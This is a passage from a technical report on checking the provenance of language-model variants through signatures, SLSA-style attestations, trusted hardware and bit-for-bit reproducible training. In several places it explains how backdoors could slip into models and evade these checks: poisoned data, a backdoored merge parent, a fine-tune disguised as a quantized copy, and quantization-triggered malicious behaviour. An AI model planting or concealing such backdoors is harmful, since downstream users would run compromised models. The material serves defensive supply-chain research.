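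In either case, the software that loads L must compare the recorded digest with the digest of the M it is about to use. The model-signing program only compares files with their manifest, so whoever deploys L has to add this check.

Using the right L with the right M does not fully determine the weights that run, because they also depend on scaling and precision. Suppose that the weight that is 0.5004 in M has a matching entry of 0.0020 in L's product BA. The formula for adapters multiplies this entry by α/r, so the weight becomes 0.5024 if α/r is 1 and 0.5044 if it is 2. In Q the same weight is 0.5, so adding L with α/r equal to 1 gives 0.5020. But if somebody first merges L into M and then quantizes the result to the same 16 values, 0.5024 rounds to 0.5 and L's effect on that weight disappears. Programs for merging adapters can also round at different points in the calculation, which gives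 slightly different weights.

To identify the running model, a deployer therefore has to record the digests of M and L, the scaling factor, the precision and the version of the merging code. If the deployer permanently merges L into M and saves the result, it can hash and sign that result as a new model. The new digest identifies exactly what runs, but doesn't show that the model was made from M and L.

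### The cost of hashing large models

A signing program signs only a short digest, so nearly all the work is hashing the model's files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured the hashing time for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 gigabytes in the tests. Hashing took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function, while saving the model took 34 seconds.

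At that slowest rate, about 0.33 gigabytes per second, hashing M would take around 42 seconds, and hashing a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 100 minutes. These figures assume that the processor hashes one piece after another. The model-signing program can split large files into parts and hash them in parallel. With 16 parts at a time, the trillion-weight model would take roughly six minutes, provided the storage could deliver more than 5 gigabytes per second. The delay is minor for a publisher that signs a model once, but a bigger problem for a company that starts many copies of a model each day and wants to check it every time.

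Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry for this second case. It hashes the tensors once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which can run thousands of small calculations at once. Their fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure came from SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors handle slowly. With SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on their main test GPU. The comparison also favours Sentry somewhat, because the ordinary processor hashed sequentially.

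Sentry's fastest method needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler one that first copied all the tensors into a single block needed 8.6 gigabytes. Sentry produced identical digests on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so a publisher and a user don't need the same hardware, but they need to use the same hashing method because Sentry's methods divide the tensors differently. Sentry can also compute a digest for each layer, which would show the layers a fine-tune had changed.

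GPT2-XL, the largest model in these tests, is small by current standards. Today's largest models also run on many GPUs at once, which Gan and Ghodsi did not test. Sentry can detect changes to a model until it enters GPU memory, but this relies on the user's own system being secure.

### Who signs, and who checks

Google (2023) proposed that hubs put a badge on signed models and that machine-learning software automatically sign models when saving them and check them when loading them. Some hubs have since started signing models.

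NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and the catalog shows a badge on signed models. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files but does not show that Meta vouches for them.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. But the hub signs whatever it receives, including a model that somebody altered before the upload. If a hub let strangers register abandoned account names, as Hugging Face did in Unit 42's study, a signature tied only to the name could make the new owner's models appear to come from the old owner.

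According to ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, Hugging Face had no signing feature of its own in late 2025, though the OMS project hoped to work with the company on one. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for June 2026 doesn't announce a signing feature either, but it reports that automated systems can now publish models by proving their identity instead of storing a secret token. This makes upload access harder to steal, but doesn't give the person downloading a model anything to check.

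Publishers can still upload their own signature files to Hugging Face. IBM does this for Granite models, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Red Hat distributes its own build of the signing program, *rh model signing*.

There appears to be no public count of signed models. NVIDIA doesn't give a number for NGC. Hugging Face has no built-in signing, so signed models are probably a very small share of the models there.

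No one seems to have published how many users check signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its package for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums but does not check the signature. To check the signature, the user has to find the exact version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate program. Few people are likely to do this unless their employer requires it.

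The model-signing program is also young. Version 1.1.1 came out in October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Its package page labels it "alpha", although the project had called version 1.0 its first stable release. Sigstore's *Releases* describes a serious bug in version 1.0. After a failed check, the command-line program could also report that the check had passed and return the code for success, so an automated system relying on that code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

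### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, as the Coalition for Secure AI claims, but only for users who check the signature against a key or identity they didn't get from that hub. These users still face several other risks.

The first is theft. Someone who steals a long-lived private key can sign any model as the publisher, and users can't tell the difference. Keyless signing reduces this risk because the temporary key soon becomes useless, but a thief who takes over the publisher's login can still request a new certificate. The publisher can find evidence of this theft by checking the log.

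A hub can also serve an old version of M that has a known flaw. The user will still accept the old signature as valid unless they learn that the publisher has withdrawn it. Users can avoid such a substitution by specifying both the expected signer and the root digest of the version they want.

A publisher can also correctly sign a model that already contains a backdoor. Google (2025) presents signing as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. But that model is itself harmful if an intruder tampered with the training data, or if B already had a backdoor when M's maker merged it. The Coalition cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but the attack is a better example of this problem. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key.

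A company can add its own signature after testing a model. ralphbean proposes that the publisher, the hub and the company's security and quality teams each sign statements about the same root digest. The company's servers then load a model only if it has the required signatures. This prevents employees from deploying an untested model by accident, but the quality team's signature is only as reliable as the team's tests. The signatures also don't help customers who use the model over the internet, because they have no files to check.

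## Signed statements that link a variant to its parents

A signed statement, or attestation, can cover a model's parents as well as its tests. M's maker can sign one naming B and C as M's parents, and B's maker can sign one naming A as B's parent. Someone who has only Q could then follow the statements back to the base.

Few makers sign statements that link a variant to its parents. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say developers rarely use cryptography to bind claims about a model's data, code and testing to the model itself, and consider this a core gap in the security of language models. For example, the list of parents on a Hugging Face model card stays the same if the uploader replaces the weights.

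### The parts of an attestation

Attestations usually use the in-toto statement format, as do OMS signatures on files, so the two can look much the same. In both cases the signer vouches for a list of files and their digests, but the signer of an attestation also makes a claim about the files' history. That claim may be false even if nobody has altered the files.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into these parts:

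- The subject is the set of files or other items that the statement is about, each with its digest.
- The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a test result.
- The predicate is the claim itself.

Software matches statements to models only by digest, so an attacker who takes over M's name can't reuse M's attestations for other files. A subject may have several digests from different hash functions, and a match on any one of them counts. An attacker could therefore exploit a weak function, so signers and users need to agree on which functions they accept.

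SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for recording how software was built. For a model, the "build" is the job that trained, merged or quantized it. Google argued in 2023 that openness about the development process would help secure models as it does ordinary software.

A SLSA build record contains a build type, which identifies the procedure, and the external parameters, which are the settings chosen by whoever requested the job. It can also list the inputs with their digests, under the heading "resolved dependencies". Finally, it names the builder, the platform that ran the job. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels of protection for these records:

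| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A build record, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

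Even level 3 requires only a best effort to list the inputs, so a record could omit one of M's parents and still comply. The external parameters, however, must be complete at that level. A build type for merges could therefore require the maker to name every parent in the parameters, and a checking program could reject any record without a digest for each parent.

### Attestations for M, Q and L

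Simplified build records for three members of the example family might look like this, with shortened, made-up digests:

| Field | M | Q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | M, 7c1e… | Q, d35b… | L, 40aa… |
| Predicate type | SLSA build record | SLSA build record | SLSA build record |
| Build type | Weighted merge | 4-bit quantization | Adapter training |
| Parameters | B: 0.6, C: 0.4 | Number format | Rank 16, α/r = 1 |
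| Parents | B, 2fa0…; C, 91d4… | M, 7c1e… | M, 7c1e… |
| Other inputs | Merge tool, version 1.3; configuration file, e08b… | Quantization tool; calibration samples | Training code; training data |
| Builder | Merge platform | Quantization platform | Training platform |

M's record doesn't list A, because the merge never used A's files. Only the records of B and C can show that M descends from A.

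The table separates parents from other inputs, but SLSA puts all inputs in one unordered list and has no label for parent models. Whoever documents the build type would have to explain how to identify them. Some developers would rather put parents in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, than in the build record, but according to SLSA, its list of inputs exists to help people analyse a supply chain recursively. The check described next works with either document, as long as the maker signs it and includes the parents' digests.

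### Following the statements back to a base

To check Q, a user's software would do the following:

1. Hash Q and find a statement whose subject has that digest.
2. Check the signature, and check that this signer may vouch for the builder named in the record. (In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for its own build platform but not for Google's.)
3. Compare the build type and parameters with what the user expects.
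4. Look at each parent's digest. If the user already trusts that model, stop there. Otherwise find a statement about it and return to step 2.
5. Report a gap wherever there is no acceptable statement.

The software should also record the digests it has visited, because two dishonest makers could otherwise cause an endless loop by each naming the other's model as a parent.

Suppose that the user trusts A, whose developer signed it, and that C's maker never published an attestation. The check then produces this result:

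```
Q
└─ M
   ├─ B
   │  └─ A   trusted
   └─ C      no statement (gap)
```

If M's record is truthful, the user knows that the merge gave a coefficient of 0.4 to the exact model with digest 91d4…. The user can try to find that model, see who signed it, and test it. C may be sound, but the user has no signed evidence that it descends from A or of what data its maker used. B's complete record doesn't make up for this missing evidence, because C's changes are mixed into weights throughout M, and Q and L inherit them.

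C's maker may also have published a statement that the user can't find. A hub might have deleted it, or M's maker might have re-saved C before merging it, which would change its file digests. The user can't tell from the result which of these cases applies. ralphbean suggests that users guard against deletion with a policy that requires particular attestations from particular signers. A missing statement then leads to rejection, whatever the reason.

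A high SLSA level for M also does not apply to C. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that each level covers a single build, because otherwise everyone would have to wait for the suppliers at the start of the chain. M can therefore be at level 3 while C is at level 0. A "level 3" badge would describe the protection of the merge job, but buyers could easily mistake it for a rating of the whole family.

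### Atlas

Atlas is a research system from Intel Labs that creates such records automatically as a model moves from one stage to the next. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, designed it for makers who rent computing from a cloud provider and share models through a hub. If B's maker used it to fine-tune A, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A program called an attestation client runs alongside the training job and hashes A, the training data and any other inputs. It asks a verification service to check them before the job uses them.
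2. The job runs inside trusted hardware, which isolates it from the cloud provider's other software. Meanwhile the client records the settings and the changes to the weights.
3. When the job ends, the client hashes B and signs a record of the whole transformation with a key generated in the trusted hardware. The record includes a hash of the attestation for each input that passed the check.
4. The client sends the record to a transparency log, which also stores the expected digests of models and software.

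Each record contains hashes of the earlier attestations as well as the parents' digests, so it identifies the exact statements that existed when the job ran. This prevents loops, because nobody can hash a record that doesn't exist yet. But an attestation that C's maker published after the merge would not become part of M's chain.

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the cloud provider, the hub and even the model's maker may be dishonest and may collude. They trust the operators of the log, the people who check the records, and the model's users. They also assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known vulnerabilities. The client should expose a maker who uses an undeclared input during a monitored job. But if the maker brings in a dataset that somebody poisoned earlier, the client will record the dataset's digest correctly and the job will train on it.

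The researchers tested an Atlas prototype by fine-tuning BERT (an older and much smaller language model) and a search-ranking model built on bases of about 2 billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, mostly from generating the records. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. The prototype also ran the verification service inside the client, so the tests didn't cover the separation between the two that the design calls for.

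Neither test involved a merge, and the paper leaves records for combinations of models to future work. The percentage could be much higher for M, because merging is so quick. At the slowest hashing speed Gan and Ghodsi measured, hashing B, C and M would take about two minutes. That would add 20% to a ten-minute merge, though few people would mind the wait.

Intel also has a command-line version, Atlas CLI, for creating and checking these records, but says version 0.1.0 is not ready for production use.

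### What trusted hardware adds

The hardware in Atlas's design is a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that protects a job's memory from the rest of the machine. It can also perform hardware attestation, which means measuring the software it loads (computing a digest of it) and producing a signed report of the result.

Suppose M's maker runs the merge in such an environment. The report identifies the merge program, and the program signs the digests of B, C, the configuration file and M with a key that never leaves the environment. The maker can no longer merge with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and then claim to have used 0.6 and 0.4. A user who knows the digest of a correct merge program can confirm the claimed coefficients without trusting the maker or the cloud provider.

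The user still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the merge program's code, since an accurate measurement of a faulty program is still valid. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing. This exclusion is significant because the cloud provider they distrust has physical access to the machines.

Merging can run on an ordinary processor, so M is a good candidate for this protection. B and C are harder to protect because people usually fine-tune on GPUs. In 2025 Spoczynski and colleagues described GPU attestation as an unsolved integration problem and left training across several machines to future work. The overhead seems acceptable where the hardware supports the job. Chrapek and co-authors, whom Spoczynski and colleagues cite, fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in two kinds of trusted environment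 with less than 10% overhead.

### A draft standard for a model's whole life

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from a model's training data to its answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, wrote it alone and intended it to become a standard, but it has no official status. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed, and no second version appears to have come out.

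The chain starts with a record of the training data, in which a single digest covers every document. A record of the model's weights follows, then an optional one for quantization, and then records of the model's deployment and its individual answers. Each record after the first contains a hash of the one before it.

The quantization record is the most detailed attempt to describe a model like Q. It contains the digests of M and Q, the quantization method, and the version and digest of the tool. For each layer it also gives two measures of how far the weights moved. If the layer has n weights, and wᵢ in M became qᵢ in Q, these are

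maximum error = max |wᵢ − qᵢ|

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − qᵢ)²

Sharif suggests that unusually large errors in a layer may indicate tampering, and that software should reject a copy whose errors exceed a limit set for its quantization method. The draft proposes no limits. Someone who has both M and Q can recalculate the errors, but someone who has only Q must rely on the signer's figures. The draft's sample record gives a maximum error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These can't both be right, because the mean of the squared errors can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is about 0.0000014.

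Limits on error would catch a crude substitution, such as a layer from an unrelated model, but probably not a careful one. In the earlier example, the 4-bit values were 0.1 apart, so rounding alone could move a weight by up to 0.05. Fine-tuning usually shifts weights by no more than 0.002. If somebody fine-tuned a backdoor into M, quantized the result and passed it off as Q, the largest error relative to the real M would rise only to about 0.052.

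Sharif also cites research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. An attacker who makes both M and Q can choose M's weights so that ordinary rounding produces the harmful version. The rounding errors would then all be normal, and the quantization record would be accurate.

The draft covers little of the example family besides Q. It has no record for merges, adapters or fine-tuning, although it mentions fine-tuning as a stage in a model's life. M's maker would have to use the record for a newly trained model, which refers to one set of training data and has no place to list two parents.

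### Trusting the signer

Attestations arguably only move trust from the model to whoever signs the statement. SLSA's build record, for example, is reliable only if the platform ran the job correctly and described it truthfully. If M's maker controls the platform, the maker can merge a backdoored copy of C and record the digest of the clean one.

Even so, the maker has signed a specific claim that others can test. SLSA level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired for forging a record, but it is unlikely to deter someone using an anonymous account on a public hub.

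A stronger safeguard is to have somebody else run the job. SLSA describes "verified reproducible" builds, in which two or more independent platforms do the same job and confirm that the results match. This suits M because anyone with B, C and the configuration file can repeat the merge with little compute. The maker could do the original merge on a laptop, because SLSA allows a hosted platform to repeat the build afterwards and sign the record.

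The platforms have to be independent, though, because if they all run the same software, an attacker may be able to compromise them all in the same way. Even independent platforms will reproduce any backdoor that was already in C. Repeating the fine-tuning of B or C costs more, and their makers may not want to show private training data to several outside companies.

Trusted hardware reduces the need to trust the platform's operator but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Users don't have to trust anyone's account of a step if they can get its inputs, repeat it themselves and reproduce the same file.

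The objection is therefore weak for merging and quantization, which outsiders can often check, but much stronger for fine-tuning, where a maker's private data may contain what a user is worried about.

### Support in signing tools and hubs

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates SLSA build records for models trained on GitHub's build platform and on Google Cloud. Its example trains a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. It leaves training that needs GPUs or takes many hours for future work.

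The project also doesn't fully support models saved as folders, partly because it hashes them differently from the model-signing program. This could break the recursive check, which finds statements by digest. The signature and build record for M might both be valid but contain different digests, so software couldn't match them to the same model. Using the OMS root digest in every statement, as ralphbean proposes, would avoid this.

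OMS isn't designed for long chains yet. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, explained on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that each signature file can hold only one predicate, so a model with a long history could have a few files of weights and tens of files of attestations. His group wants version 2 to combine all the attestations in one file, including, for example, a claim that one model is a quantized copy of another.

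In July 2026 the group was still discussing the format. One proposal, which ralphbean favours, is a text file with one signed statement per line. Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line, and that some programs wouldn't be able to interpret every type of statement. The Coalition for Secure AI says future releases of the model-signing program are intended to support signed provenance.

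Atlas borrows its format for signed records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which uses it for photos and videos and has extended it to AI. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* allows the record for an AI-generated output to list the model as an ingredient, so that a viewer can look up the model's origin too.

NVIDIA and Kaggle sign model files, but no major hub appears to require signed statements of parentage or to follow them automatically. The recursive check on a typical merged model today would probably fail at the first step because a signed statement would be missing.

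## Rebuilding a variant from its recipe

Even without a signed statement, an outsider can check the maker's recipe for M by following it. The outsider downloads B and C, repeats the merge with the maker's configuration file, and compares the digest of the result with that of the published M. Software developers call this a reproducible build. A match shows that the published file is exactly what the recipe produces, whether or not the maker is honest. If the digests differ, the maker may have lied about the recipe or merely forgotten a detail, such as the version of the merging tool, and comparing digests can't distinguish the two.

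Some variants are much easier to rebuild than others:

| Variant | What the recipe must specify | What can still prevent a match | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, as a weighted average | Digests of B and C, coefficients, precision, tool version | A tool that rounds differently | A laptop is enough |
| M, merged with DARE | The same, plus the random seed and generator | Different random choices | A laptop is enough |
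| Q, by simple rounding | Digest of M, number format, tool version | A tool that rounds differently | A laptop is enough |
| Q, by a calibrated method | The same, plus the calibration samples and their order | Different hardware | Usually a GPU |
| L | Digest of M, training data and their order, settings, seed, software versions | Different hardware | A GPU, often for hours |
| B or C | The same, with A's digest instead of M's | Different hardware | Often several GPUs |

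### Merges and quantized copies

A weighted average is the easiest merge to repeat. Each weight in M takes two multiplications and one addition, and no weight depends on any other, so the way the computer divides up the work doesn't affect the result.

The precision of the arithmetic does matter. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, the weight that is 0.5010 in B and 0.4995 in C rounds to about 0.50098 and 0.49951. A tool that merges these values in 32 bits and then rounds the result to 16 gets about 0.5005. A tool that does everything in 16 bits, including storing the coefficients 0.6 and 0.4, gets exactly 0.5. No user would notice the difference, but it changes the digest. If an update changed a merging tool's precision, nobody could rebuild older merges with the new version. Makers should therefore record the version they used and, ideally, keep a copy of it.

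Other merging methods are harder to reproduce exactly. SLERP depends on the angle between the parents' weights, which is calculated by adding up millions of products, so the order of addition can affect the result. DARE drops changes at random. If two people each use it to drop 90% of B's changes, but with different random choices, their choices will differ for about 18% of those changes.

Recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, isn't always enough to repeat these choices. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Gensyn, points out that ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each produce a different sequence from the same seed. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can even depend on how the software splits up the work. The maker can avoid this problem by publishing the full list of choices. At one bit per weight, the list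 for a model with 7 billion weights takes less than a gigabyte per parent.

Quantizing M by simple rounding is about as easy to repeat as a weighted average. Calibrated methods run sample texts through the model and adjust the rounding based on the results. Repeating this requires the same samples and may also require the same type of GPU, because running the model involves long sums that can come out slightly differently on different GPUs.

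The checker's rebuilt M sometimes differs slightly from the published one. If some weights differ by a single rounding step (about 0.0005 for a weight near 0.5), the likely cause is a difference in precision. But fine-tuning usually shifts weights by no more than 0.002, which is only about four such steps, so small differences don't rule out tampering. The checker can instead use the copy of M they built from B and C.

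### Why training is harder to repeat

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the available numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million has no effect. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Training multiplies matrices, and each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. A GPU divides this sum among parallel threads and then combines their results. Different types of GPU combine them in different orders, which can change the total slightly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute the different orders to differences in the number and size of the processing units and in the time it takes to fetch data from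 memory. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these small differences accumulate. When the researchers trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same data order and seed, the weights moved further apart as training went on.

Results can vary even on one machine. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) reports that supposedly identical runs of a model with an adapter produced different numerical outputs. The paper investigates a step that multiplies the model's internal values by one of the adapter's thin matrices. To save time, the GPU splits each sum in this step among several groups of threads. If each group adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run.

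Many machine-learning frameworks have a "deterministic mode" that prevents this. A maker who wants others to rebuild an adapter has to turn the mode on before training. An outsider can't use it later to repeat a run made without it, because nobody recorded the order in which the GPU added the numbers.

Deterministic mode makes results repeatable only on the same machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a GPU. For L, determinism may be enough if the maker used a common GPU and recorded the exact software versions, because a checker can rent the same type of GPU. Determinism becomes less useful as that GPU goes out of production.

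Many recipes don't achieve even that. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a paper about AI tutoring, acknowledges that its adapters can't be retrained bit for bit because nobody fixed the seed. The released adapters reproduce all the reported analyses, so readers can check how the adapters behave, but they can't verify that the stated training produced them.

### Recording the direction of rounding

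Srivastava and colleagues developed a way for a trainer and an auditor with different GPUs to get identical weights. The trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds each layer's result to 32. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes almost all the differences.

Rounding fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. In decimal terms, suppose one GPU gets 1.2349999 and another gets 1.2350001. Rounded to two places, these become 1.23 and 1.24, and the two training runs diverge from there. The trainer therefore records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds in the same direction when repeating the calculation.

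If the auditor always copied the trainer's rounding direction, it would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 1.2300001 and rounds down to 1.23. An auditor who gets 1.2299999 must round up to match. The trainer therefore records a direction only for results near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds all the others normally.

The researchers tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The method increased the trainer's time by 20% to 40% and the auditor's by 30% to 70%. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per training step, or about 20 gigabytes for 1,000 steps. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded directions per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones.

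A dishonest trainer could try to steer the result by choosing the rounding directions. If n results are close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, since n is small and all these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

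### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a trainer and an auditor get different digests, a third party needs to find out who is wrong, preferably without repeating the whole training run. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, another Gensyn project, propose the following procedure:

1. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies and accepts the result if their final digests match.
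2. If they don't match, each company sends the digests of checkpoints from, say, 20 points in the run. A referee, who can be the client, finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
3. The companies repeat only the stretch before that checkpoint, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. They continue in this way until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
4. They compare digests of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and find the first difference.
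5. The referee checks that operation, repeating it if necessary, to see which company made the error.

If the companies save N checkpoints at each level, the share of the training they have to repeat is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 20 checkpoints, this is about 5%. Storing them takes a few hundred gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. The referee needs about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

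The procedure guarantees the right result as long as at least one company is honest. If all of them return the same wrong model, there is no dispute and the client accepts it, so it is essential to choose companies that are unlikely to collude.

The honest companies must also get identical results on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that always adds numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, it calculates many entries at once but adds up the products for each entry one after another. RepOps therefore needs no rounding log. It also doesn't rely on Srivastava and colleagues' assumption that differences between GPUs stay within the extra bits, which Arun and colleagues say isn't guaranteed.

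The closest test to adapter L was LoRA fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which took 126% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software. Two companies must each do the run, so the total computation is about 4.5 times that of a normal run. This version of RepOps worked only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time, so it could not handle fine-tunes that need several GPUs.

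### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. Gensyn says anyone can repeat any training step on a single computer and get exactly the same bits, whether the computer has an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor.

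This required control over every part of the training that could vary:

- **Arithmetic.** A newer version of RepOps fixes the order of every sum. It also settles smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all other hardware do so too.
- **Random numbers.** RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The tenth number is therefore the same on every machine, however the software divides the work.
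- **Data.** The seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. With R GPUs, GPU number r processes window Wₘ if m divided by R leaves a remainder of r. Adding GPUs changes who processes each window, but not the order of the data.
- **Communication.** After each GPU works out how its share of the data should change the weights, the GPUs add up these changes in a fixed order. An auditor with one computer calculates them one at a time and adds them in the same order.

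Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a digest for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor repeats a step and compares the digests. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so it would take around 20 minutes on one GPU of the same type, and much longer on a laptop. Repeating the entire run on one such GPU would take more than three years. Gensyn wants many volunteers to cover the whole run by checking different steps. Its paper reports no results from outside auditors, but Gensyn compared digests itself whenever it restarted training from a checkpoint and repeated some steps.

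The paper gives unusually detailed figures for the cost. Each node in this table is a server with eight GPUs:

| Training method | Tokens per second, one node | Tokens per second, six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a digest for every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

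On six nodes, the reproducible 8-bit version was about 5.2 times slower than ordinary training. Computing the digests added about 6 seconds per step, raising the total slowdown to 6.7 times. When both versions ran at 16-bit precision on one node, the reproducible one was 12 times slower. This is far worse than the 126% overhead in the earlier LoRA test, perhaps because that test compared two 32-bit runs and ordinary software gains most of its speed at lower precision. The overhead of rebuilding a typical 16-bit fine-tune may therefore be higher than 126%.

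Open-1B also ended up with a loss (prediction error) about 0.2 nats higher than a comparison model trained with ordinary software, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability. Gensyn trained Open-1B in 8-bit precision to recover some of the lost speed, while the comparison model used 16-bit precision. The gap therefore doesn't show that a fixed order of addition makes a model worse, and is better understood as an indirect effect of fixing the order.

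Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. It is building a service for training models on a network of untrusted GPUs, and the service needs a way to check their work. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary. An auditor who uses RepOps also relies on software from the company under audit. A flaw in the library could affect the original training and the audit in the same way, so a check with independently written software would be more convincing.

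Open-1B is also a pretraining run, whereas B, C and L were made by fine-tuning. The same techniques should work for fine-tuning, which uses similar operations and usually far fewer steps. But the most direct evidence that different GPUs can produce an exact match is still Srivastava and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which used a model about 60 times smaller than A. Arun and colleagues measured the speed of LoRA fine-tuning on a model slightly larger than A, but only on one type of GPU.

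### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and co-authors introduced in 2021, does not require an exact match. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts the run if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints, allowing for differences in hardware.

This tolerance is also the method's weakness. Srivastava and colleagues cite three papers, including "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think" (2023), in which researchers forged such proofs or showed that the proofs could fail to verify training correctly. The checkpoints also take up a lot of space. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step reduces the errors but would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log.

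A related method, proof-of-training-data, checks whether each checkpoint has temporarily memorised the examples that the trainer claims to have just used. It resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but assumes that models memorise recent examples. Donaghy and colleagues warn that both methods could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with only a few examples. The methods may still help catch a company that charged for training it didn't do.

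### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All the methods so far require someone other than the trainer to see the training data. A zero-knowledge proof lets B's maker keep the data secret. The maker publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and then produces a proof that training on the committed data, starting from A, gives B. Anyone can check the proof quickly without repeating the training, so differences between GPUs don't matter.

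Producing the proof is slow. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Adapters are more manageable because most of the weights stay frozen. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a proof of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For one training step on a single example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. A modest fine-tune might have 1,000 steps of 16 examples each. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, the proofs and commitments would take about 51 days on one GPU at the lowest of these rates,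 for a model with 3 billion parameters.

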